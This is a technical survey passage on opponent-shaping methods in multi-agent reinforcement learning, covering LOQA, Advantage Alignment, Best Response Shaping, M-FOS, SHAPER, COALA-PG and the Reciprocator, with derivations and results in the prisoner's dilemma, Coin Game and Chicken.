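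The prisoner's dilemma shows how this produces reciprocity. Suppose that both players cooperate half of the time, whatever happened before. Each then expects −1.5 per round. A round in which the opponent cooperates has an average advantage of 1 for the agent, and a round in which it defects has an average advantage of −1. If the agent now cooperates, its own advantage is −0.5 on average and the opponent's is 1. Rounds before the last one average out to zero, so the modified advantage of cooperating is

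- −0.5 + βγ² after the opponent cooperated,
- −0.5 − βγ² after the opponent defected.

With γ = 0.96, the update favours returning cooperation once β exceeds about 0.54, and it always discourages cooperation after a defection. LOLA's update from the same starting point had the same pattern, with the assumed step size η in place of β.

The tally is a crude record of what the opponent did. In this example, the opponent cooperates in both cases, but the agent's advantage is 0.5 if the agent also cooperates and 1.5 if it defects. LOQA's advantage also mixes the effects of both players' actions. Zhou and colleagues designed their own method to isolate the effect of the opponent's action.

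The program also departs from the derivation by adding up past advantages without discounting them and dividing by the number of steps so far, which Duque and colleagues found to work better. They set the weight β to 0.3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.25 in the Coin Game.

### How Advantage Alignment relates to LOLA and LOQA

Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term is the same as theirs, except that LOQA multiplies each past advantage by 1 − π̂₂, as in the gradient above. A LOQA agent therefore gives little weight to moves that its opponent was almost certain to make.

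They also write LOLA's shaping term as a sum of products of the two players' advantages. This requires the gradients of the opponent's log-probabilities, one for each action in each state, to be mutually orthogonal. No policy satisfies this exactly, because the probabilities in a state must sum to 1, which makes the gradients depend on one another. The result therefore shows that the methods are related, but not that they are equivalent.

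By a further theorem, the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, because every action that a player takes there has an advantage of zero. Advantage Alignment therefore does not push agents away from a good equilibrium, whereas LOLA does in the tandem game. But mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the extra term does not help two agents that always defect to stop defecting.

Something must therefore keep the agents from reaching mutual defection early in training. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, attribute this partly to an error in the critic. While the agents are improving, the critic's estimates lag behind. Outcomes therefore tend to be better than it predicts, and the tally is positive on average. The extra term then encourages actions that help the opponent, whatever the opponent has done. If βγ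 times the average tally equals 1, this part of the update is the same as training on the sum of the players' rewards. The bias fades as the critic catches up, and an agent with a perfect critic would not have it. So some of the early cooperation may not be a response to the opponent's behaviour.

Because the modified advantage contains no policy model, it fits into standard policy gradient algorithms. It also works with continuous actions, for which LOQA's denominator becomes an integral that is too hard to compute. With more than two players, the agent replaces A₂ with the sum of the other players' advantages. Later work applied the method to larger environments. The agent still needs A₂, which it gets from a second critic trained on the opponent's rewards.

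### Best Response Shaping: an opponent that has finished learning

At the other extreme, the opponent can be modelled as having already learned everything it can about the agent. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) argue that an opponent that keeps optimising can exploit an agent that looks only a few learning steps ahead, as POLA agents do. They instead train the agent against an approximate best responder. If even this opponent gains nothing by defecting against the agent, a weaker one should not gain either.

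The best responder is a neural network called the detective. It must adapt to any policy the agent might have, so it takes information about that policy as an input. Before each move, the detective simulates what would follow if it took each available action and then moved at random. In the Coin Game, it runs 16 simulations of four steps. The average returns show how the agent would respond, and the detective uses them and the history of the game to choose a move.

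Training alternates between the two players. The detective learns to maximise its return against past versions of the agent, with noise added to their parameters for variety. The agent then learns to maximise its return against the detective. The agent's update has the same form as LOQA's, with the detective in place of π̂₂, so it also differentiates through a policy model. The detective is not needed after training.

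A third kind of training step has the agent play against itself and maximise its return as if it controlled both players. In a symmetric game, this is equivalent to training on the sum of both players' rewards, which departs from the pure self-interest behind LOLA. Training against a best responder makes an agent hard to exploit, but the shared reward makes it generous. Without this step, agents in the prisoner's dilemma learned a tit-for-tat that opens with a defection, so two copies never cooperate. With exact gradients, they learned extortion. In the Coin Game, agents trained without the step did not cooperate with copies of themselves and exploited unconditional cooperators.

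### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

All three methods produced policies close to tit-for-tat. Aghajohari and colleagues trained a LOQA agent with one parameter for each of the five memory-one situations. Training took 4,500 updates, each using 2,048 games of 50 rounds, or about 9.2 million games in total. This took roughly 15 minutes on one Nvidia A100, a graphics processor common in AI research.

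The LOQA agent's probabilities did not reach 0 or 1. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest this is because the modelled opponent can never be certain to take an action, and because once the agents nearly always cooperated, they had few defections to learn from and became less likely to retaliate.

Duque and colleagues used recurrent networks that read the whole history of play in 16-round games. Across ten runs, their agents also ended close to tit-for-tat, and each experiment took 50 minutes. Lee and colleagues later had little success reproducing the prisoner's dilemma results of either method.

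The test of Best Response Shaping used six-round games, which were short enough that a search through every sequence of moves open to the opponent could replace the detective. The agent's moves came from its policy, and the opponent followed the sequence that gave it the highest return. The agents learned tit-for-tat across ten runs.

### Results in the Coin Game

The Coin Game experiments compared the methods with POLA on a 3×3 board. The table combines results from the LOQA and Best Response Shaping papers, which both used games of 50 steps. Scores are rewards per step, and times are for one A100 GPU.

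| Agent | Against itself | Against an opponent that takes every coin | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOQA | 0.30 | −0.05 | 2 hours |
| Best Response Shaping | 0.33 | −0.11 | 48 hours |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 | 8 hours |
| Unconditional cooperator | about 0.35 | −0.31 | none |

LOQA and Best Response Shaping agents cooperate almost fully with themselves. POLA agents cooperate less but lose slightly less to a constant defector.

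Aghajohari and colleagues added a more demanding opponent, which uses Monte Carlo tree search to approximate a best response. Before each move, it plays out many possible continuations against the agent's actual policy. It cooperated fully with Best Response Shaping agents but defected against POLA agents, and earned more against them than an unconditional cooperator would have.

This may be because POLA agents retaliate less often. In games between the two kinds of agent, when a POLA agent cooperated and its partner defected, it retaliated at the next opportunity in 31% of cases, compared with 84% for Best Response Shaping agents. The POLA figure comes from only 72 cases, however, because Best Response Shaping agents rarely defected first.

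Advantage Alignment agents played in a similar league, with 16-step games and a larger penalty of 3 points for a lost coin. They cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and a constant defector could not exploit them. Overall, they performed about as well as LOQA agents. Each experiment took 30 minutes, but Duque and colleagues did not compare running times with POLA or any meta-game method.

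### How much faster LOQA is

On the 3×3 board, LOQA trained in 2 hours and POLA in 8. LOQA's time is uncertain, though, because the paper's main text gives 2 hours with 8,192 parallel games, while the appendix gives 15 minutes with 512. With the 6,000 updates listed in the appendix, LOQA would have played between 3 million and 49 million games in total. POLA used 1.2 million games per update.

The gap was larger when Aghajohari and colleagues increased the board size, up to 7×7. They compared LOQA with POLA and M-FOS (the meta-game method from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*) in three runs each. They set three standards, each requiring a minimum score both between copies of an agent and against a constant defector. LOQA met each standard at least ten times sooner than POLA or M-FOS. It met the strictest standard in every run on boards up to 6×6 and in two of three runs at 7×7. No POLA or M-FOS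 run met that standard on any board larger than 3×3.

The speed-up is probably real, since a LOQA update takes little more computation than an ordinary policy gradient update, but the comparison favours LOQA in some ways. Aghajohari and colleagues set the strongest standard high because LOQA scored much better than the others on large boards. They also ran POLA and M-FOS with the published settings at every board size, and limited POLA to 10 hours. The tenfold figure is for computing time, much of which POLA spends on simulated games rather than playing against a real opponent.

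### What the methods still require

| Method | Assumption about the opponent | Information about the opponent | Differentiates through a policy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOQA | It favours actions with higher Q-values | Its rewards, or its critic | Yes |
| Advantage Alignment | It favours actions with higher Q-values and keeps learning to raise its return | Its rewards | No |
| Best Response Shaping | It plays a best response to the agent | Its payoffs, to train the detective | Yes |

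All of these methods require information about the opponent's goals, but not its parameters or learning rule. Duque and colleagues acknowledged this when they tested Advantage Alignment in a negotiation game. They made both players' private valuations public so that their agents would not have an unfair advantage over ordinary learners.

The behavioural assumption can also fail. Aghajohari and colleagues note that LOQA cannot shape an opponent whose choices do not follow its Q-values. A slow learner may keep taking an action long after that action has stopped earning reward, and the model would then overestimate the agent's influence on it.

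The original experiments did not test this case, because the agents trained in self-play and often also against stored earlier versions of themselves. Removing self-play made LOQA agents only slightly less cooperative with each other, but they still trained against LOQA agents. After training, the agents played with fixed policies. As Zhou and colleagues observe, LOQA has therefore only been shown to shape other LOQA agents. The tree-search opponent adapted to the agent it faced by searching with access to that agent's policy, not by learning from play.

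## Treating the other agent's whole learning run as one long game

LOLA uses a formula and LOQA uses Q-values to predict how an opponent will change. A meta-game method uses trial and error instead. The agent plays against many learning opponents, each from the start of its learning to the end, and training reinforces whatever behaviour earned the most over the whole run. This requires no model of the opponent's learning rule and no derivative of its learning step.

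Counting the whole run can also change which behaviour pays. Take the opponent from LOLA's worked example, which ignores the past and cooperates with probability y. Let y start at 0.5 and let the opponent's step size be 0.05. Against tit-for-tat its gradient is 1, so y rises by 0.05 after each match until it reaches 1. Against constant defection its gradient is −1, so y falls at the same rate. The agent's rewards per round are then:

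| | Tit-for-tat | Constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| First match | −1.50 | −1.00 |
| Second match | −1.45 | −1.10 |
| Fifth match | −1.30 | −1.40 |
| Eleventh match onwards | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| Average over 100 matches | −1.03 | −1.95 |

An agent that looks one learning step ahead considers only the second match, where defection still scores higher. LOLA also moves towards defection at this step size. An agent that counts all 100 matches prefers tit-for-tat. A designer could also move LOLA towards tit-for-tat by having it assume a step ten times larger, but that works here only because the opponent's gradient never changes.

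Neither policy is the best available. If the agent can change its policy between matches, it earns more by playing tit-for-tat until the opponent cooperates and then defecting in the last few matches. A long horizon makes influencing the opponent more valuable without making the agent cooperative.

### M-FOS: a whole match as one move

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* turns this idea into a standard reinforcement learning problem by defining a meta-game on top of the original game. One step of the meta-game is a whole match. The meta-state is the pair of policies from the previous match, the meta-action is the agent's choice of policy for the next one, and the meta-reward is the agent's return in that match. The opponent's learning rule determines which meta-state comes next, so it is part of the meta-game's rules, and the agent only has to experience its effects.

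A meta-policy with parameters ω chooses the meta-actions. Training searches for the ω that maximizes the expected total of V₁(θ₁, θ₂) over all matches in a lifetime, where θ₁ and θ₂ change from match to match. The method is model-free because it learns from these totals alone, without predicting how the meta-game will unfold.

M-FOS has two versions, since a small table can describe a policy in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the Coin Game.

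| | Version that reads policies | Version that reads trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on | Prisoner's dilemma and other matrix games | Coin Game |
| Input after each match | Both players' probabilities for all five situations | A batch of games from the last episode |
| Meta-action | The agent's five probabilities for the next match | A list of numbers that the agent's playing network takes as an extra input |
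| Meta-reward | Exact expected return | Total reward in the episode |
| Meta-policy | A small network without memory | A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step |

The version that reads policies has privileged access. It also assumes that the two current policies determine the opponent's next update, because otherwise a network without memory would not be sufficient. That was true of every opponent in the original experiments, but it is false for an opponent with a replay buffer or an optimiser such as Adam, because both keep information from earlier matches. The other version has no access to the opponent's policy, but Lee and colleagues note that its observations in the Coin Game include both players' rewards.

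### One lifetime, step by step

Training consists of many lifetimes, and both versions follow the same procedure:

```
choose initial parameters ω for the meta-policy
repeat until training ends:
    give both players new policies θ₁ and θ₂
    for each match in the lifetime:
        play the match with θ₁ and θ₂
        add the agent's return to the lifetime total
        the opponent's learning rule produces a new θ₂
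        the meta-policy produces a new θ₁
    adjust ω to raise the lifetime total
```

The two players learn on different timescales. As *Leading the Pack* (2023) explains for this family of methods, the opponent takes a learning step after every match, while the shaping agent keeps its parameters fixed until the lifetime ends. Within a lifetime, the shaping agent adapts only through what it observes or remembers.

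M-FOS plays the first match with a random policy by default, which can lower its score. In Chicken, two players drive at each other and choose whether to swerve. If only one swerves, that player loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if they crash, both lose 100. After a single update, a LOLA agent usually commits to going straight, and M-FOS averaged −0.94 against it. When M-FOS could also learn its opening policy, it committed first and averaged 0.5.

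Any general-purpose optimiser can do the last step of the procedure. The matrix-game experiments used both PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates the best network found so far. The choice of optimiser affected the results against LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. PPO found a cooperative strategy that gave M-FOS −1.03 per round and LOLA −1.02, while the genetic algorithm found a strategy that gave M-FOS −0.73 and LOLA −2.09. An optimiser can learn from practice which of the strategies it has tried works best, but it may never try a better one.

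### The self-play curriculum

Two M-FOS agents avoid LOLA's regress of higher-order updates because each learns only from its own returns. But this makes them independent learners in the meta-game, so the original problem reappears there. The meta-game has several equilibria, and which one they reach depends heavily on where they start.

M-FOS therefore has a separate training schedule for self-play. A parameter λ gives the probability that an agent's next partner is a naive learner rather than another M-FOS agent. Training begins at λ = 1, so each agent first learns a good response to naive learners. Training then lowers λ gradually to 0, at which point the agents play only each other. The inspiration was the tracing procedure, a game theory method in which players start from a shared expectation about one another and revise it step by step until they reach an equilibrium.

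The paper describes this schedule only in general terms, but Lee and colleagues recovered it from the program. In the prisoner's dilemma, λ falls by 0.0015 per update and reaches 0 at update 667 of 1,024. In the Coin Game it reaches 0 at update 200 of 1,000.

With this schedule, pairs of M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, and most of their final policies were close to tit-for-tat. Lee and colleagues reproduced the result, averaging 2.99 on a scale where mutual cooperation gives 3. In the Coin Game, only one of their three runs with the original program reached the passing score they had set.

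The reciprocity comes from the curriculum. M-FOS agents that Lee and colleagues trained only against naive learners had the second-lowest self-play score of nine methods in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) suggest that the curriculum works because agents first learn to extort naive learners and then push each other towards cooperation. The cooperative scores come from agents that trained together, so they don't show how an agent would fare with one it hadn't trained with.

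### SHAPER: one network and two kinds of memory

The Coin Game version of M-FOS needs two networks. One tracks the opponent's learning and passes a list of numbers to the other, which plays the game and whose memory resets after each episode. SHAPER, introduced in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, replaces both with a single recurrent network that chooses every action. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only at the end of the lifetime. For matrix games, using one network reduced the number of parameters from 5,360 to 1,104.

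The paper distinguishes two kinds of memory. An agent needs memory within a match, which the paper calls "history", to respond to what the opponent has just done, as tit-for-tat does. With memory across matches, called "context", the agent can see how the opponent's behaviour changes after each update and so tell, for example, how fast the opponent learns or whether it has stopped learning.

An earlier method called the Good Shepherd has neither kind. It trains one fixed policy, so an opponent that keeps learning can eventually find the best response to it. This is a serious weakness in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, and one wins a point if the coins match and the other if they differ. The Good Shepherd could not beat a naive learner at this game, but SHAPER and M-FOS could.

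Two experiments tested the kinds of memory separately. In the first, SHAPER played the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that stopped learning after two matches, which had never happened in training. From then on, the best plan was to exploit the frozen policy. SHAPER responded to the change and averaged −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 for a version without memory across matches.

In the second, the researchers erased SHAPER's memory after every match of matching pennies. Its score fell from 0.5 to 0 when matches lasted two rounds but stayed at 0.5 when they lasted 100, because a long match reveals the opponent's current policy well enough. Memory across matches therefore matters most when each match is short or the way the opponent learns can change.

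The Coin Game was a poor test of memory. The Good Shepherd did about as well there as SHAPER, because an agent can often tell from the board what has just happened. For instance, if both players and a coin are on the same square, the players have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, so one of them took a coin of the other's colour.

SHAPER learns by evolution strategies. The program makes many copies of the network with small random changes to the weights, plays out lifetimes with each copy, and shifts the weights towards the changes that scored highest. Each lifetime is treated as a single score, so its length doesn't make gradients harder to calculate. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, switching from PPO to evolution strategies roughly doubled M-FOS's score. However, a single score doesn't show which of the thousands of actions in a lifetime helped.

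### COALA-PG: giving each action the right credit

A policy gradient can use that information because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. Meulemans and colleagues showed that this credit is easy to assign incorrectly when the opponent learns from several games at once, as most reinforcement learners do. Such an opponent plays B copies of a match in parallel and then makes one update based on their average, so an action in one copy affects the opponent's later behaviour in all of them.

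SHAPER addresses part of this problem by mixing each copy's memory with the average memory of all the copies, so that every copy has some information about the whole batch. The mixing had little effect on SHAPER's results, though it helped M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma. It does not determine how much credit each action should get.

COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) answers this with a short derivation.

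1. The agent wants to maximise its total reward over a lifetime, averaged over the B copies.
2. By the policy gradient theorem, every action should get credit for all later rewards in all copies, divided by B.
3. The opponent's policy stays fixed until the match ends, so an action cannot affect the other copies before then. Their rewards from the current match only add noise, and the agent can leave them out.

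Write R_now for the remaining reward of the current match in the action's own copy, and R_later for the reward of all later matches, added up over every copy. The update is then the sum, over all actions in all copies, of

∇log π₁(a | h) · (R_now + R_later) / B,

where h is everything the agent has observed in that copy since the lifetime began. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average.

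Summing over the copies, instead of averaging, is important. The opponent averages over its batch, so one action changes the opponent's update only by an amount proportional to 1/B. Averaging the agent's gradient would shrink this signal again.

The rule that Meulemans and colleagues found in M-FOS's program differs only in that it divides R_later, but not R_now, by B, which gives the current match B times too much weight. With 16 copies, a point gained now counts as much as 16 points gained later. In a social dilemma, defection increases reward now and reduces it later, so this error favours defection.

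Meulemans and colleagues measured the effect by training the same recurrent network with each rule on the prisoner's dilemma, with 16 copies and lifetimes of 20 matches. Three quarters of the training opponents were naive learners and the rest were agents of the same kind. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other, while those trained with M-FOS's rule defected, as did agents trained with a plain policy gradient that ignored the other copies.

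Lee and colleagues had to rebuild COALA-PG from the paper because its code is not public. Their version learned to shape naive learners faster than the original but did not reproduce the cooperation in mixed groups.

The error in M-FOS's rule does not always prevent shaping. It does not affect M-FOS's own prisoner's dilemma results, which used exact returns. In the Coin Game, M-FOS trained with 512 parallel games and still learned to outscore naive learners, possibly because shaping there sacrifices little immediate reward. In the SHAPER experiments, a skilled player could stop a beginner from learning just by reaching the coins first, which also earns points in the current match.

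COALA-PG is closely related to LOLA. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent remembers only the current match and each simulated naive learner starts with the actual opponent's parameters, COALA-PG follows the gradient of a LOLA-like objective, the agent's total return while the opponent takes several learning steps. COALA-PG treats each learning step as a random result of the games just played and reinforces the actions that led to favourable steps, whereas LOLA differentiates through the step. LOLA's derivatives contain more detail than these samples when its model of the opponent is accurate, but they can be misleading when the model is wrong.

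During training, COALA-PG still needs some information about how the opponent learns: which games feed into the same update, when that update happens, and whether the opponent is a naive learner. It needs the last because it uses an ordinary policy gradient for opponents that are not naive learners. After training, the agent acts only on its own history and must infer from it what kind of opponent it faces.

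### The need to restart the opponent

All three methods avoid the derivatives that LOLA requires, but they must be able to reset the opponent, which is a different kind of privileged access. The reset happens in the pseudocode line that gives both players new policies. M-FOS starts each lifetime with an untrained opponent, and SHAPER draws a new one. COALA-PG starts the opponent with a policy from a stored set, lets it learn for one lifetime and then discards what it has learned.

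Training depends on these resets because each lifetime yields one total, and the agent can judge a way of shaping only by comparing many totals from similar starting points. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS used 4,096 lifetimes for each change to ω. If the opponent kept what it had learned, the second lifetime would begin where the first ended, perhaps with an opponent that had settled on defection and hardly changed, leaving the agent little learning to observe.

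Resets also give the agent a large advantage, so Meulemans and colleagues decided against testing COALA-PG against LOLA. They expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA just as it extorts naive learners. A COALA-PG agent would meet a fresh LOLA agent in every lifetime and learn in detail how it reacts, while no LOLA agent would last long enough to observe the COALA-PG agent changing.

An agent cannot do this with a real counterpart. A company, for example, cannot reset a competitor's bidding program to its first day of trading several thousand times to find out how best to influence it. Weis and colleagues add that these methods strictly separate naive learners, which update quickly, from meta-learners, which observe those updates. In practice, both agents may be learning from the same matches.

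### Practising on simulated learners

The usual reply is that the agent can practise on simulated learners, which the designer can restart as often as necessary. After this training, SHAPER and COALA-PG agents need neither resets nor any view of the opponent's policy in the real game. The simulated learner can also use anything that runs on a computer, including replay buffers and Adam, whereas LOLA needs a formula it can differentiate.

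Some evidence supports this reply. In tests, trained SHAPER agents still shaped naive learners that had new starting policies. In the grid-world prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER trained on lifetimes of 500 matches, but its score hardly fell when it was tested over 1,000. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* also reports that shaping worked on language models with different starting policies.

However, these opponents differed in where they started or how long they played, not in how they learned. M-FOS's results against LOLA do not show how it handles an unfamiliar way of learning either, because it had practised on LOLA. Lee and colleagues' Chicken tournament is a harder test. They used milder payoffs, with 3 points each if both players swerve, 4 for going straight against a player who swerves, and 0 for a crash. M-FOS and SHAPER, both trained only on naive learners, had learned to go straight until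 the other player gave way. Each earned about 3.9 per round against a naive learner. When they played each other, they kept crashing, so M-FOS earned 0.06 per round and SHAPER 0.26.

Simulation is also harder in complex games, where a beginner may need far more matches to learn to play sensibly than a lifetime contains. In some of their experiments with a larger grid game, Meulemans and colleagues avoided this problem by starting each naive learner as a copy of one of the agents in training. Copying works only because both kinds of player use the same network, and it makes the simulated opponents more like the agent than like an unknown rival.

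A trained shaper has therefore learned how to influence the kinds of learner in its simulator. LOLA's formula contains an explicit assumption about the opponent's learning rule, while in a meta-game method the assumption is implicit in the choice of practice opponents. The designer can broaden that assumption by adding more kinds of learner, but each addition requires more lifetimes of practice.

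## Rewarding an agent for returning good and harm

A meta-game method needs many complete learning runs because the agent benefits from influencing a learning opponent only in later matches, after the opponent has updated its policy. Another approach is to reward the agent immediately for behaviour that is likely to steer the opponent in a useful direction. This reward is intrinsic, meaning that the agent's own program calculates it and adds it to the reward from the game.

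Zhou and colleagues designed the Reciprocator, an agent that earns an intrinsic reward for returning good with good and harm with harm. Otherwise it is an ordinary policy gradient learner. It and its opponent play a match, update their policies and play again. The Reciprocator needs no resets, no earlier practice against simulated opponents and no model of how the opponent learns.

### Measuring what one player does to the other

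An agent must recognise a favour before it can return one. Its own reward is a poor guide to whether the other player helped, because that reward depends on both players' actions. Zhou and colleagues therefore define value influence as how much one player's action changes the other's expected return, compared with the first player's average action.

Call the Reciprocator player 1 and the opponent player 2. If they take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, the opponent's influence on the Reciprocator is

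I₂→₁ = Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) − Σ π₂(b | s) · Q₁(s, a₁, b),

where the sum runs over the opponent's possible actions b. This sum is the counterfactual baseline. It gives the return that the Reciprocator could have expected if the opponent had acted as it usually does and the Reciprocator had still taken action a₁. The Reciprocator's influence on the opponent, I₁→₂, has the same form with the roles exchanged, so it uses the opponent's Q-values and averages over the Reciprocator's own actions.

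Influence includes later effects as well as immediate ones. A move that changes nobody's reward now still has influence if it makes a better or worse state more likely. In the Coin Game, the Reciprocator estimates the two parts separately, using one network for immediate rewards and another for the probabilities of the next state. To estimate a baseline, it trains a network on the same targets but leaves the influencing player's action out of the input, so the network learns to output an average over that player's possible actions.

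### The influence balance and the reward

The opportunity to return a favour may come many steps after the favour itself. The Reciprocator therefore keeps a running balance with the opponent:

B(t) = B(t − 1) + I₂→₁(t) − I₁→₂(t).

Help from the opponent raises the balance and harm lowers it. The last term moves the balance back toward zero when the Reciprocator repays a favour or punishes a harm. Without this term, a single offence could justify punishment for the rest of the match.

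The intrinsic reward at step t is the previous balance multiplied by the influence of the Reciprocator's present action:

B(t − 1) · I₁→₂(t).

The reward is positive if the two factors have the same sign, so the Reciprocator gains by helping an opponent that has helped it and by harming one that has harmed it. The gain is larger when the debt is larger or the response is stronger. The program multiplies this reward by a fixed weight and adds it to the reward from the game.

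### Two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In this example, only immediate payoffs count, and each baseline is calculated with a 50% chance of cooperation. If the Reciprocator cooperates, it gets −1 when the opponent cooperates and −3 when the opponent defects, for an average of −2. The opponent's cooperation therefore has an influence of +1, and its defection −1. If the Reciprocator defects, the two payoffs are 0 and −2, and the influences are again +1 and −1. The game is symmetric, so the Reciprocator's actions have the same influence on the opponent.

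| | Opponent | Reciprocator | Intrinsic reward | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 |
| Round 2 | Cooperates | Defects | −2 × −1 = +2 | −2 + 1 + 1 = 0 |

Cooperating in round 2 would have earned the Reciprocator −2 instead of +2. If the opponent had defected again in that round, the balance would have stayed at −2 and the Reciprocator would have earned another +2 by defecting again. The Reciprocator thus has a reason to keep punishing until the opponent cooperates, as a tit-for-tat player would.

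With a balance of +2, the signs reverse, and cooperating earns 4 more than defecting. That is more than the 1 point an agent loses by cooperating in the game itself. The prisoner's dilemma experiments used a weight of 5, which raises the difference from 4 to 20.

If both players take the same action, the balance does not change. Two players that have always cooperated therefore have a balance of zero, and the Reciprocator earns nothing extra for continuing. The formula rewards repayment rather than cooperation itself, so the Reciprocator can also gain by first doing harm, which raises the balance. With these fixed baselines, it could defect once against an unconditional cooperator to bring the balance to +2, then collect +2 for every later cooperation.

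### Why the opponent's learning responds

Suppose the Reciprocator has learned to answer defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation. Unless the opponent discounts the future heavily, the opponent's Q-value is higher for cooperating than for defecting, so its own learning should favour cooperation.

LOQA uses the same effect but differentiates through a model of the opponent's policy. The Reciprocator doesn't need this derivative. The sign of the balance determines whether to raise or lower the opponent's return. The intrinsic reward arrives in the same match as the action that earns it, so an ordinary policy gradient can learn from it.

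The method has even more in common with Advantage Alignment. The intrinsic reward, summed over a match, contains the product of the opponent's influence at each step and the Reciprocator's influence at every later step. Advantage Alignment uses the same kind of product, with advantages in place of influences. But value influence isolates the effect of one player's actions, whereas an advantage mixes the effects of both. Advantage Alignment also has no term that settles the account.

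However, the intrinsic reward is only a proxy for successful influence. A Reciprocator earns it for a well-timed punishment even if the opponent never changes its behaviour. Zhou and colleagues list this as one of the method's limitations, because the agent maximises its combined reward within one match and does not measure how well its reciprocation works over several matches.

### Baselines that lag behind the policies

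Both baselines depend on policies that change during learning. The Reciprocator is designed to update its estimates slowly. In the sampled prisoner's dilemma it updates them once every three policy updates, and in the Coin Game it trains them on a replay buffer of the last four batches of matches.

One reason is that the policy update treats the baselines as constants. If the baseline for the Reciprocator's own actions followed its policy exactly, the average influence of those actions would be zero in every situation, and no policy would earn more intrinsic reward than any other. When the baseline stays nearly constant, an agent that helps more often than before has a positive average influence, and the policy gradient can move it further toward helping.

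Slow baselines also make the Reciprocator harder to exploit. If an opponent switched to constant defection and the baseline adjusted after a single match, defection would immediately count as the opponent's normal behaviour, with an influence of zero, and the Reciprocator would record no further harm. A slow baseline still compares the defection with the opponent's earlier behaviour for a while.

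Training is otherwise standard. After each batch of matches, the program calculates the intrinsic rewards, adds them to the rewards from the game and runs PPO on the total, without computing any second derivatives.

### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Zhou and colleagues first ran a round robin in which the agents differentiated the exact formula for the game's value. The opponents included M-MAML, which learns a good starting policy by differentiating through the later updates of both players. The table gives average rewards per round, with standard errors below 0.01.

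| Opponent | Reciprocator's reward | Opponent's reward | A naive learner's reward against the same opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 | −1.52 |
| M-MAML | −1.05 | −1.13 | −1.28 |
| M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.06 |

The Reciprocator came close to full cooperation with every opponent. The naive learner also did better against it than against any other kind of agent. M-FOS gained a small advantage over the Reciprocator but a much larger one over the naive learner, earning −0.65 to the naive learner's −1.88, so the Reciprocator resisted most of the exploitation. M-FOS had also trained on thousands of parallel runs against restarted opponents. These scores don't show how much play a Reciprocator needs, because exact gradients make learning much easier than it would be in most games.

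In a second experiment, the agents learned from sampled matches of 32 rounds. The Reciprocator again led a naive learner to cooperate during a single course of learning, but its own rate of cooperation rose and fell repeatedly.

1. A strong intrinsic reward leads the Reciprocator to a cooperative form of tit-for-tat, and the naive learner starts to cooperate.
2. When the naive learner cooperates almost every time, cooperation becomes its normal behaviour. Its influence falls towards zero, and the intrinsic reward shrinks.
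3. The reward from the game now dominates, so the Reciprocator behaves like a naive learner and begins to exploit its partner.
4. This harm makes the intrinsic reward negative. The partner also defects more often, which makes its actions less predictable and restores their influence. The Reciprocator returns to cooperation.

The cycle comes from measuring influence against the opponent's usual behaviour. A reliable partner eventually gets no credit for being reliable.

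### Results in the Coin Game

The Coin Game experiments used 32-step matches on a board with one coin of each colour. The penalty for a lost coin is 1 point in the paper's text but 2 in its diagram. Only 2 is consistent with the paper's reported expected score of zero for collecting coins indiscriminately. Each update used 2,048 parallel matches, and all results are averages over eight runs.

A naive learner trained with PPO came to prefer coins of its own colour when paired with a Reciprocator, and both players ended with positive scores. The naive learner still collected about as many coins in total, so the Reciprocator had changed its preference without blocking its progress. M-FOS instead reached the coins first, and the naive learner collected far fewer of either colour. M-FOS also used more episodes, because each meta-episode on its learning curve contains 16 of them.

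Two Reciprocators learned to leave each other's coins alone and scored about 8 points each per match. Zhou and colleagues compare this with about 2 points for LOLA-OM, a figure they took from the original LOLA paper. That comparison is weak evidence because the original LOLA program had bugs. The Reciprocators also clearly scored higher than M-FOS, and this comparison is more informative because Zhou and colleagues ran both methods themselves.

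Zhou and colleagues did not run a full round robin in this game because the Reciprocator's learning rule does not fit LOLA's assumptions, and the Reciprocator learns so slowly that training M-FOS against it would have taken too much computation. The SHAPER experiments also showed that the game is a weak test of memory, but Zhou and colleagues lacked the computing power to try more demanding games.

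### What the Reciprocator has to observe

Zhou and colleagues assume that every agent observes the full game state and all players' actions and rewards. The Reciprocator needs the opponent's rewards to estimate Q₂, and without Q₂ it cannot determine whether its own action helped or harmed the opponent. It estimates the opponent's usual behaviour from play, so it does not need the opponent's parameters or exact policy.

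This requirement is easier to meet in some games than in others. In the Coin Game, anyone who knows the rules can work out both scores from the board and the moves. In a negotiation, how much the other side values an item is usually private, so a Reciprocator could not calculate its influence.

The designer must also choose the weight on the intrinsic reward, which was 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in the Coin Game. The right weight depends on the scale of the payoffs because the intrinsic reward is a product of two influences. Doubling every payoff in a game quadruples the intrinsic reward but only doubles the reward from the game. Zhou and colleagues chose the weights by hand and left automatic tuning to future work.

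### Whether the added reward changes the dilemma

Two agents that earn extra for returning favours are no longer playing for the original payoffs, so their cooperation may show only that the new game is easier. Zhou and colleagues reply that the intrinsic reward encourages an agent to shape its opponent, which can lead to cooperation, but does not reward cooperation itself. The formula partly supports this, since steady mutual cooperation earns nothing extra in the worked example and harm is rewarded when the balance is negative.

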